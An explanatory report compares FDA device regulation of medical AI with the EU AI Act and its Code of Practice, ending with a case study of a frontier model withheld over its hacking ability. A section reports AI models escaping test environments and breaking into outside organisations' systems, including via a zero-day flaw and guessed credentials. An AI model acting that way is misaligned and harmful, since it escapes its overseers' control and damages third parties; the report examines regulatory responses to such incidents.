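Risk-benefit approval and conformity assessment already cover software that uses AI to read scans, flag irregular heartbeats or calculate drug doses. These devices are the closest existing test of how the two regimes would work for general-purpose AI models, because makers can change the devices after release and find it hard to show in advance how they will behave. But the devices are much narrower than a general-purpose model, since each has a stated medical use.

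The FDA keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. The list had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026), up from 1,451 at the end of 2025, according to IntuitionLabs. IntuitionLabs notes that the FDA finds entries by searching public summaries for AI terms and cautions that the list is not comprehensive, so the true number is probably higher. The agency authorised 331 AI devices in 2025, MedTech Dive reports, compared with 18 in 2016. Sandalow and colleagues found that 77% of the devices listed in July 2025 were for radiology. Most AI devices make predictions from data, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, and do not generate text.

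Very few AI-enabled medical devices went through risk-benefit approval. In *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, Kim (2026) counts over 1,200 AI devices and reports that the FDA authorised 96% of them through 510(k), the route for devices similar to one already on sale. Kim argues that comparing a new device with an existing one does not suit machine learning, because a trained model is a set of statistical relationships and not a mechanism. Two programs that detect the same tumour on the same kind of scan will make different mistakes if they were trained on data from different patients. Kim suggests regulating medical AI as a drug or creating a new FDA centre for it.

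Few makers have tested whether AI devices help patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals for every AI device authorised by early December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had studies that measured outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. A search like this misses trials that don't name the device, and software that just measures an organ faster may not need a trial that measures survival. But even if the search missed nine trials in ten, about three quarters of the devices would have no registered prospective trial.

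### An insulin app with a chatbot

UpDoc is a phone app for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. A clinician enters a treatment plan, including the insulin type, the starting and maximum doses, and the target blood glucose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms by typing or by talking to a chatbot, and the app replies with the next dose. The FDA received the application on 29 September 2025 and cleared the app 85 days later, according to its clearance letter (FDA, 2025).

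The predicate was d-Nav, an older app that also calculates the next insulin dose for adults with type 2 diabetes. UpDoc's maker told the FDA that the two apps had the same intended use but differed in three main ways: UpDoc lets patients enter data by voice or chat, takes account of symptoms, and can lock itself and tell the patient to seek medical help. The FDA put UpDoc in class II, the middle risk class, under a regulation written for lung-function calculators that the agency also uses for drug-dose calculators.

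The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists two main kinds of evidence. The company tested whether patients and clinicians could carry out the app's critical tasks without dangerous errors. It also submitted software documents, including test results, a risk analysis and an account of the app's cybersecurity. The summary lists "Clinical Studies" as "Not applicable", so the FDA cleared the app without a trial comparing its users' blood glucose control with that of d-Nav users or patients whose doctors adjusted their insulin.

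The argument for skipping a trial is that the chatbot does not choose the dose. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) infers from the public documents that the chatbot turns what the patient says into structured data and that a separate program applies the clinician's rules to those data. If so, the main danger is that the chatbot records a fact incorrectly. If a patient says "one hundred and fifteen" and the app records 150, the dosing program will apply the rules correctly but give the wrong dose. The clinician's maximum dose and a cap on each change limit the harm, but the FDA's decision summary does not report how often such errors occur. The FDA also did not publish which language model the app uses, if any.

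A Stanford trial that ended in 2022 randomly assigned patients to an earlier voice-based system for managing insulin. The trial provides some evidence for the general idea, but the company did not rely on it for clearance and did not describe its product as based on large language models until 2024.

It is unclear whether the FDA counts UpDoc as a generative AI device. In June 2026 the company announced that the FDA had cleared what it called the first software device with patient-facing language models, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026). Three months later a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorised any generative AI device. The department may see UpDoc as a dose calculator with a new way to enter data. Innolitics also raised the possibility that the announcement referred to a later version of the app, whose clearance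 the FDA had not yet published.

### Changes that a maker plans in advance

The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in 2019, to avoid a full review of every software update, and accepted the first in 2020, before Congress gave it explicit authority in 2022. Sandalow and colleagues describe the three parts that a maker has to submit with its original application:

1. A description of the changes, including which parts of the device may change and how often.
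2. A protocol for making them, which covers the data, any retraining, the tests for each change and how the maker will tell users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the maker will deal with problems.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then make a listed change without a new submission if it follows the protocol. For changes outside the plan, the usual rule applies, so the maker needs a new clearance for any major change to the intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Making such a change without clearance is illegal.

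UpDoc's plan has six categories of change. The table applies the rules to some examples, the last three of which are hypothetical.

| Change to UpDoc | New submission? |
|---|---|
| Add a newly approved insulin | No, it is in the plan |
| Change the highest dose that a clinician can set | No, it is in the plan |
| Add carbohydrate counting for doses at meals | No, it is in the plan |
| Translate the app into Spanish | No, it is in the plan |
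| Offer it to patients with type 1 diabetes | Yes, because the intended use changes |
| Let a language model choose the dose | Yes, because the plan requires fixed dosing rules |
| Replace the language model that records what patients say | Depends on whether it could significantly affect safety |

Some of the permitted changes are substantial. Carbohydrate counting, for example, gives the app a new way to calculate insulin doses, and a mistake could cause dangerously low blood sugar. In return, the company accepted strict tests. Every automated test must pass, data from a new source must exactly match what a patient would have entered by hand, and the dose must still follow fixed rules.

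These tests suit a calculator, which should always give the same answer to the same question, but an exact match is usually the wrong test for a language model because it can word its answer differently each time. The last row of the table may matter most in practice, because companies that rent a model from a developer such as OpenAI have to switch when the developer retires it. None of UpDoc's six categories covers this.

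A change control plan combines risk-benefit approval with conformity assessment. The FDA judges the device and the plan once, and the maker then checks its own updates against requirements set in advance. This works when the maker can predict its updates and describe a test that each must pass, both of which would be hard for a general-purpose model.

### Recalls of AI devices

In the best-known study of AI device recalls, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues looked up each of the 950 AI devices on the FDA's list in the agency's recall database in November 2024. They then sorted the devices by the testing described in the FDA's public summaries: none, tests on existing data, or a prospective trial.

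Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, some several times, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these, 109 were for errors in diagnosis or measurement. Others were for physical or biochemical hazards, which probably had little to do with AI, since the list includes whole scanners as well as software.

Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share that Dubin and colleagues reported for 510(k) devices in general. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the FDA had cleared many of the AI devices only recently and their later recalls had not happened yet. The researchers also calculated the share of devices with no recall after one, three and five years, which accounts for the recent clearances.

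| Time since clearance | Devices with no recall | Average yearly risk of a first recall since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 96.6% | 3.4% |
| 3 years | 93.5% | 1.6% |
| 5 years | 91.8% | 0.9% |

The risk was about twice as high in the first year as in the next two. This is consistent with hospitals finding faults that testing before sale had missed.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall compared with devices that reported it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If 4% of validated devices had a recall, about 10% of similar unvalidated ones would. The researchers adjusted for medical specialty, type of company and whether clearance came before 2020. They could not tell whether validation prevented faults or whether more careful companies both ran trials and built better software. Some makers may have run tests that the FDA's summaries left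 out.

In the same study, publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. But large companies also sell more units, which the study did not adjust for, and may be better at reporting faults. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers.

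These findings do not show that AI devices are recalled more often than others. About 8% of AI devices were recalled within five years. In Dubin's study, which followed devices for two to twelve years, 10.7% of all 510(k) devices and 16.1% of radiology devices were recalled. Recalls may also be a worse measure for AI than for implants. A doctor may see no sign of failure when a program misses one tumour in ten, and a maker can fix a fault through an ordinary software update that the FDA never lists as a recall. A 2025 review cited by Healthcare Brew found that AI programs with good results before sale often did worse in ordinary hospitals.

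Lee and colleagues propose either requiring prospective tests before clearance or granting clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. The second option would get devices to patients sooner and still require evidence, but it works only if the FDA is willing to withdraw products that hospitals have come to rely on.

### Devices based on language models

Generative AI is harder for the FDA to assess than software that labels a scan, because patients can ask it anything and it can answer in many ways. The agency held its first advisory committee meeting on devices that use generative AI in November 2024. In a background paper for the committee, the FDA said that how to regulate these devices was an open question.

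According to Sandalow and colleagues, the committee wanted makers to disclose a model's intended use, its training data and how often it makes things up. Members recognised that a device company might be unable to get this information from the developer of a commercial model. They also discussed whether independent bodies should do the testing, which would bring the American system closer to Europe's. A second meeting, in November 2025, considered mental health, and experts there worried about people using ordinary chatbots for therapy.

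In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a fuller set of ideas that it stressed were not guidance or even draft guidance. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that the FDA would rate a device's risk on two scales. One is how much the software does by itself, from giving information, through recommending an action, to acting without supervision. The other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong answer. An app that summarises a leaflet would be low on both scales, and one that adjusted insulin without a clinician's plan would be high on both.

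The agency would then test the device somewhat as medical boards test doctors. First, the maker would run it through *benchmarks*, reusable sets of questions and cases that test clinical knowledge and safe behaviour. For the next step, "clinical confirmation", Lenz lists several methods: trying the device on past patients' records, using actors who play patients, or running it alongside clinicians without letting it affect care. Riskier devices might need a prospective study. After release, the maker would repeat the benchmarks and have clinicians review samples of the output.

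One weakness of the comparison with doctors, which the 2024 committee had already raised, is that AI systems don't reason as people do. Examiners can infer a lot from a good exam result because they know what other people with that result can do. A model might pass the same exam and then make a mistake that no doctor would. Testing on real cases reduces this problem, but Lenz points out that the FDA did not explain how makers should decide what counts as a pass.

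The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale if makers monitor their devices closely afterwards. Lenz says the agency has offered this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. The trade is risky if monitoring is weak, since Grennan and Town found no measurable learning from ordinary use of stents when nobody linked products to outcomes. But chatbots can record every conversation, so a maker could learn from use if it paid clinicians to read enough of the transcripts.

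The FDA assesses the finished product and its intended use, not the model inside it. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the device maker would remain responsible for testing even if another company supplied the model. The model's developer could voluntarily file confidential information with the FDA, and device makers could refer to that file in their own applications. Assessing the product lets the agency avoid judging a general-purpose model as a whole, but a device maker may have to answer for a model that it can't inspect and that the developer may change.

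This approach does not cover the chatbots that most people use, such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer medical questions but currently fall outside the FDA's remit. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that such chatbots were among the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. Because the rule depends on a product's stated purpose, companies have a reason to keep that purpose modest. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, said that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by sticking to administrative tasks.

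The FDA is also letting some products reach patients without prior authorisation through a pilot called TEMPO, which exempts companies from premarket requirements while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice. The pilot could produce the evidence that Lunde found missing, but patients would be using the products while companies gather it.

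Hundreds of patients, clinicians and companies had commented on the FDA's ideas by November 2026, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the two risk scales but asked for refinements. Covington warns that formal rules could take years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance came years later.

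### The burden of repeated evaluation

In 2024, Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, and two colleagues wrote in the medical journal *JAMA* that the effort needed to evaluate AI models repeatedly "could be beyond any current regulatory scheme", MedTech Dive reports. They were concerned that one evaluation before sale is not enough, because a model's performance depends on where and when hospitals use it. They added that neither developers nor clinicians were fully equipped to keep assessing AI locally, and that even a model that only summarises a doctor's notes can add a diagnosis that nobody discussed.

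If the FDA re-evaluated every device on its list once a year, it would do about 1,600 evaluations, nearly five times the number of AI devices it authorised in 2025. Checking each device at even ten hospitals would take 16,000 evaluations. Meanwhile, the agency's staff fell by about 2,500, or nearly 15%, between 2023 and September 2025, according to Sandalow and colleagues.

Califf and colleagues concluded that industry would have to do much more of the assessment and that regulators, companies and universities should develop better assessment tools. A repeat evaluation could cost far less than the first if software ran most of the tests. But if companies assess their own products, the public depends on their honesty, and the PIP case showed how long a dishonest maker can deceive an assessor who mostly reads its documents. Califf's argument is therefore a good reason to automate tests and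 share the work, but a weaker reason to leave assessment to the companies.

### How EU device law and the AI Act overlap

AI medical devices in the EU are subject to two laws. The 2017 device regulation requires a notified body to assess most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a device that needs this assessment or a safety component of one. The maker must then also use training data that is relevant and sufficiently representative of the intended patients, and design the software so that it keeps logs and people can oversee it. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but the EU has moved to postpone them.

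Under the AI Act, the notified body that examines the device also checks the AI requirements, provided that it has the expertise, so the device does not need a second assessment. This avoids duplicate paperwork but adds to the work of bodies that are already slow and would also need staff who understand machine learning.

The AI Act has its own version of the change control plan. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the manufacturer specified at the first assessment do not count as a "substantial modification" that would require a new assessment. The manufacturer must still follow the device regulation's separate rules on changes.

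The device reform that the Commission proposed in December 2025 would remove most of the overlap. The AI Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices. Instead, the Commission would take them into account when writing detailed device rules, so manufacturers would have one law to follow. Until the Commission wrote those rules, however, manufacturers would have no specific duty to use representative training data, and training a model on unrepresentative patient data is one of the most likely causes of failure in an AI device.

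For devices that use another company's model, the FDA's proposal would let the model's developer choose whether to file information. The AI Act goes further and generally requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to the companies that build on them.

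## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act requires conformity assessment and a CE mark for most high-risk AI, as EU law does for lifts, toys and heart valves. It doesn't require developers to get a certificate or approval before releasing a general-purpose AI model, but developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce their models' risks and report to the European Commission.

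### Conformity assessment for high-risk systems

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways under the EU AI Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024). It can be part of a product already covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device or a lift, or it can be used for a listed sensitive purpose, such as hiring, lending, marking exams or policing.

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, has to manage the software's risks, train it on suitable data, document how it works and make sure that people can oversee it. The company then assesses itself by checking its documents and quality system against the Act. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and enters the software in an EU database. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as face or emotion recognition, can need a notified body, and their makers can usually avoid one by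 fully applying harmonised standards.

For regulated products, the assessment that the product already needs also covers the AI requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, clarifies that adding AI does not by itself oblige a maker to use a notified body. If the law covering the product lets the maker rely on harmonised standards instead of a notified body, the maker can still do so, as long as it also applies standards that cover the AI requirements.

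The amendments also change who picks the assessor for a few systems. PIP, the French implant maker, chose its own assessor. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model can no longer do so if the system needs an outside assessment. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for the assessment and delegates it to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf and can lose the work if it performs badly. The company still pays, but the change removes much of the conflict of interest found in the medical device system. The rule will rarely apply because it excludes medical devices and other regulated products, which leaves mainly biometric systems.

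### Late standards and new dates

The Act's requirements are broad. For instance, they require an appropriate level of accuracy without specifying what level is appropriate for a program that ranks job applicants. CEN and Cenelec, the European standards bodies, set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to write the harmonised standards that are supposed to supply such details. Slides from Danish Standards' *AI Governance and Standards Summit* (2025) describe the committee's main principle as "international first", meaning it reuses international standards where they cover the same types of risk as the Act. That condition is hard to meet because many international standards help an organisation manage risks to itself, while the Act covers risks to other people's health, safety and rights.

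The Commission originally set a deadline of April 2025 for the standards. They were still late in July 2026, as were many of the national authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act depends on. The EU gave these delays as its reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

| Rules for | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and lending | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
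| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

A high-risk system that is on sale before the rules start applying to it is exempt until its design changes significantly. If it is intended for public authorities, it must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. This exemption should matter less than the similar one for older hip implants, because companies rarely leave software unchanged for years.

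Assessors could also be designated late. Notified bodies for devices and other products can check AI requirements for now, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Designation of device bodies has recently taken 745 days on average. At that pace, a body that applied on the last day would be designated in February 2030, 18 months after the rules for AI in products begin. The amendments let these bodies submit a single application under the AI Act and the relevant product law, which may shorten the wait.

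### What developers of general-purpose models have to do

The Act places two sets of duties on developers of general-purpose models. Every developer must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. There are some exceptions for open-source models. A developer whose model poses *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale harm that could come from the most advanced capabilities, has four further duties:

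1. Evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave.
2. Assess and reduce the systemic risks.
3. Report serious incidents to the AI Office.
4. Protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

The law presumes that a model belongs in this second group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. A floating-point operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb for estimating the total is

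training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it would take 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. A developer can argue that a model over the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model under it as posing systemic risk.

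A general-purpose model has no single intended use to determine how strict the rules are, so the Act relies on compute, which a developer can calculate before training is finished. But compute is a poor guide to danger, and the threshold is becoming outdated. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to these duties, wrote in a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they had assumed the systemic-risk duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They cited estimates, however, that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 within a few years, and urged the Commission to consider using its power to change the threshold. The threshold was still 10^25 in the version of the Act in force in late July 2026.

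Developers can follow the Code or show that they comply in another way, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, but Meta refused to sign when the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing gives less protection than following a harmonised standard would. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the article under which a developer that follows such a standard is presumed to comply. No such standard exists yet for general-purpose models, and the 2026 amendments state that codes of practice do not give this presumption. The Commission could therefore find that a developer followed the Code and still broke the law.

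### One model through the Code of Practice

Suppose a developer is training a model that will pass the threshold and be its most capable yet. The developer starts by writing or updating a "safety and security framework". This describes how the developer will decide whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards it will need as its models become more capable, and who in the company is responsible. The developer must also include a forecast of when its models will reach the next level of risk. During training, it runs quick tests at points chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of computing.

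Before release, the developer carries out a full assessment, starting by identifying the risks. The Code names four that every developer must consider: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, loss of human control over the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer also has to look for other risks and describe how each might lead to harm.

The developer then analyses each risk. For cyberattacks, it might give the model hacking tools and a simulated company network and measure how far the model gets without help. It combines such results with other evidence to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be.

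In the third step, the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself. For each of the four named risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. In a simplified example for cyberattacks, a tier 1 model could help a novice exploit known flaws, and a tier 2 model could break into a well-defended network by itself. The developer must explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss capabilities and users can get around safeguards.

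If the risks are too high, the developer adds safeguards and returns to the first step. It might train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor accounts for misuse or offer the model only to selected customers. A developer that follows the Code cannot release the model until it has judged the risks acceptable.

*Third-party evaluators*, organisations that are neither the developer nor the government, must normally test the model too. Under the Code, the developer can skip this step if the new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for evaluators and found none qualified. The first exception resembles the FDA's 510(k) comparison with an older device. The developer chooses the evaluators, as device makers choose notified bodies. Unlike notified bodies, which can refuse a certificate, the evaluators can only report what they found.

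Finally, the developer writes a model report for the AI Office. It explains why the risks are acceptable, what would make that conclusion wrong, and what the internal and external tests found.

| Stage | Deadline | What the AI Office gets |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Two weeks after passing the threshold, or after learning that the model will | Notice of the model |
| Framework | Four weeks after notification and two weeks before release, whichever is earlier | The framework, within five business days |
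| Release | Full assessment finished beforehand | The model report, or an interim one followed by the full report within 15 business days |
| On sale | Usually every six months for a developer's most capable models, sooner if something undermines the report | An updated report |
| Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | A first account of the incident |

The AI Office may therefore receive the main evidence on the day the public gets the model, or later. Developers have to evaluate advanced models before release, but official statements about this requirement can give the impression that the AI Office also gets the evidence by then. In July 2026, for example, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that advanced models "must be evaluated" before they go on the EU market (Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on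 the Action plan on Cybersecurity*).

### Whether benefits can count

Under the Code, developers do not have to weigh a model's benefits against its risks. No step in the assessment involves estimating benefits, and the Act defines risk only by the probability and severity of harm. The Act's rules for high-risk systems require the remaining risk to be acceptable but, unlike the EU's 1993 medical device directive, do not mention benefits.

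The Code treats benefits mainly as something safeguards should preserve. The introduction to its safety chapter encourages developers to find precise safeguards, such as ones that block help with biological weapons "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". This guidance affects how a developer reduces a risk but doesn't change how much risk it may accept. Because developers write their own acceptance criteria, a developer could try to include benefits in them, but it would have to persuade the AI Office that the model's usefulness makes a risk acceptable.

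A fixed limit on risk can keep out a product that does more good than harm. For example, a rule that allowed no extra strokes would have rejected the SAPIEN heart valve, which prevented far more deaths than it caused strokes. But leaving benefits out has an advantage for AI, because the developer makes the decision itself and earns money from the release, so it has an incentive to overestimate the benefits. The FDA could weigh deaths against strokes because it had no stake in the valve and had evidence from a randomised trial.

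Benefits could still count later, if the Commission wanted to restrict a model. EU law requires the Commission's actions to be proportionate, so the developer could argue that users would lose too much.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The law firm Steptoe notes that the 2026 amendments did not delay them. The Commission acts through the AI Office, which can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if the office suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code.

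The Commission can then order a developer to comply with the Act, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also restrict the sale of a model, or withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million.

These powers could let the Commission act almost as forcefully as the FDA, but the burden of proof is different. Edwards had to convince the FDA that its valve deserved approval, and Americans could not buy it in the meantime. A frontier model goes on sale when its developer releases it, and it stays on sale unless the Commission finds grounds to intervene. The Commission also cannot fully recall a model whose developer has published its parameters for download, because existing copies would remain in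 use.

The AI Office is small for this work. In 2026, before the enforcement powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of the news service Agence Europe. The drafters of the Code wanted 100 people in the safety unit. If 15 companies each released three models a year, those 40 people would have to read 45 new model reports, plus updates and incident reports, and carry out any investigations. Virkkunen said the EU would pay for more capacity to evaluate models, especially for cybersecurity, and aimed to have it working by 2027.

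### AI agents that escaped their test environments

The Commission's first inquiries concern harm during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that the models were taking part in cybersecurity evaluations and got in through a *zero-day* flaw, one still unknown to the software's maker. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

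Google also disclosed a similar incident in September, according to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. During a test of its hacking ability, a Gemini model looked up information online, guessed login credentials, and got into three outside companies' systems.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing a report by Euronews). Virkkunen did not name the companies, but said in October that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

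On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December the Commission had not announced a formal investigation.

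### The dispute over the research exemption

The Act may not cover these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the inquiries raise the question of whether the law applies to models that escape from tests. The Act has two research exemptions, according to the text reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal. One covers models built and used solely for scientific research, so it does not apply to OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial models. The other covers any research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service.

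The second exemption is the companies' best argument, since both incidents happened during tests. Under *Recital 25*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, the exemption includes testing aimed at a commercial product, which strengthens the argument. Lawmakers wanted to avoid regulating every laboratory experiment.

However, the exemption covers testing before release, so it may not protect a company that was testing a model already on sale. It also excludes "testing in real world conditions", which might apply here because Hugging Face is a real company. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not describe an accidental escape well.

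The Commission could also avoid the question by looking at what the companies did about models they had released. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Under this argument, the tests would be exempt, but a developer that sells a model must have assessed its risks adequately, and an escape during testing is evidence of whether it did. Developers that signed the Code have promised to assess risks throughout development, including before release. But a voluntary promise can't extend the Act to activities that the law exempts.

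The Commission's strongest argument seems to be the one based on released models, but the Commission would need to connect each incident to a particular model on the EU market. If it can't, the company is still subject to the rest of EU law, which the exemption doesn't cover.

Requiring approval before sale would not have prevented these incidents either, since they happened before any decision about sale or were unrelated to one. The United States controls dangerous testing of medical devices separately, by requiring the FDA's permission before a trial like Edwards's can begin. The AI Act has no equivalent requirement for a developer that wants to test how well a model can hack.

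### Advantages of leaving release to developers

The main advantage of the EU's approach is speed. Notified bodies often take more than a year to certify a high-risk device. A frontier developer may replace its model sooner than that, so a certificate could arrive after the model was out of date. Under the Code, the developer decides when to release the model based on its own assessment, and the AI Office can study the report while people use the model.

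Checking models after release also makes sense because nobody fully understands them in advance. According to an introductory passage of the Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a model's full range of capabilities may become clearer once it is on the market. Regular updates to the model report give developers a reason to look for what their tests missed. A company that runs its model on its own servers can often see how people use it, unlike the makers of coronary stents.

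The Code also gives developers some legal certainty about procedure by telling them which risks to consider, what to report and when. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. But a developer can deliver every document on time and still not know whether the Commission will agree that its risks are acceptable.

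Because no agency has to approve a model, no agency can keep a good one off the market by mistake or through lack of staff. Developers can also try new safety methods without asking permission, which is most useful while nobody knows which methods are best. The Code encourages alternative methods that work at least as well as those it describes.

### Checking a process without an agreed safety level

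The best argument against the Code is that it covers how a developer decides whether a model is safe enough but doesn't set the level of safety the model must reach. Suppose two companies test models that both complete 60% of a set of simulated cyberattacks. One company has chosen to add stronger safeguards above 50%, and the other above 80%. Both could follow every step of the Code, yet only the first would add the safeguards. The second may also attract more customers, because its model refuses fewer requests.

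The Code limits this problem by requiring developers to justify their tiers and to use "state-of-the-art" methods. But the state of the art is largely what the leading developers already do. If they all use weak tests for manipulation, for example, a new developer can meet the standard with a weak test. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has published a safety framework template with example wording and blanks to fill in. It is based mainly on the Code, though METR cautions that it may not fully comply with it. A template is useful to a small company, but it also lets a company produce a complete framework without much thought about the thresholds.

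The device cases show two ways checking a process can fail. DePuy's ASR hip met the European standards for wear tests and still damaged patients, because the tests did not show how the hip would behave in the body. PIP's assessor checked the company's procedures while PIP filled implants with the wrong gel. Similarly, the tests in a developer's model report could miss a dangerous ability, or the developer could leave out bad results. Outside evaluators make both failures less likely if they get enough access and time. The Code's drafters also asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, because existing legal protections were limited.

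An FDA-style regulator would also lack an agreed safety level, and would have to use the same imperfect tests to decide how much help with a cyberattack is too much. But it would apply one judgement to every company and could publish its reasons, as the FDA did for the SAPIEN valve. The Commission could move in that direction without new powers by rejecting a developer's justification and explaining what the limit should be. By early December 2026 it had not decided any case under these rules, so developers were still setting their own limits.

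## Weighing the risks and benefits of one model: Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, largely because it was so good at hacking. No regulator had to approve the decision, and the US executive order on frontier models came later. But Anthropic published its tests, and a government institute and an independent research group also assessed the model's hacking ability. With this evidence, we can consider how the model would have fared under risk-benefit approval and under conformity assessment.

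### The decision to hold the model back

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the organisations that got access on 7 April included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. The terms of access limited them to cybersecurity work, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use.

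In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The public waited nine weeks for a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, which went on general sale on 9 June with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, did not require the wait. Under the policy, Anthropic assessed four dangers: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, *misaligned* models (models that pursue goals their developer did not intend), and AI that greatly speeds up sensitive research. It judged that catastrophic risk remained low and stated in a footnote that the policy was not its reason for holding the model back. The reason was the danger of hacking by customers,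 which was not one of the four.

### How good the model was at hacking

An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then write an *exploit*, a program or input that takes advantage of the flaw. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives Claude Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits as one of Anthropic's main reasons for limiting the model's release.

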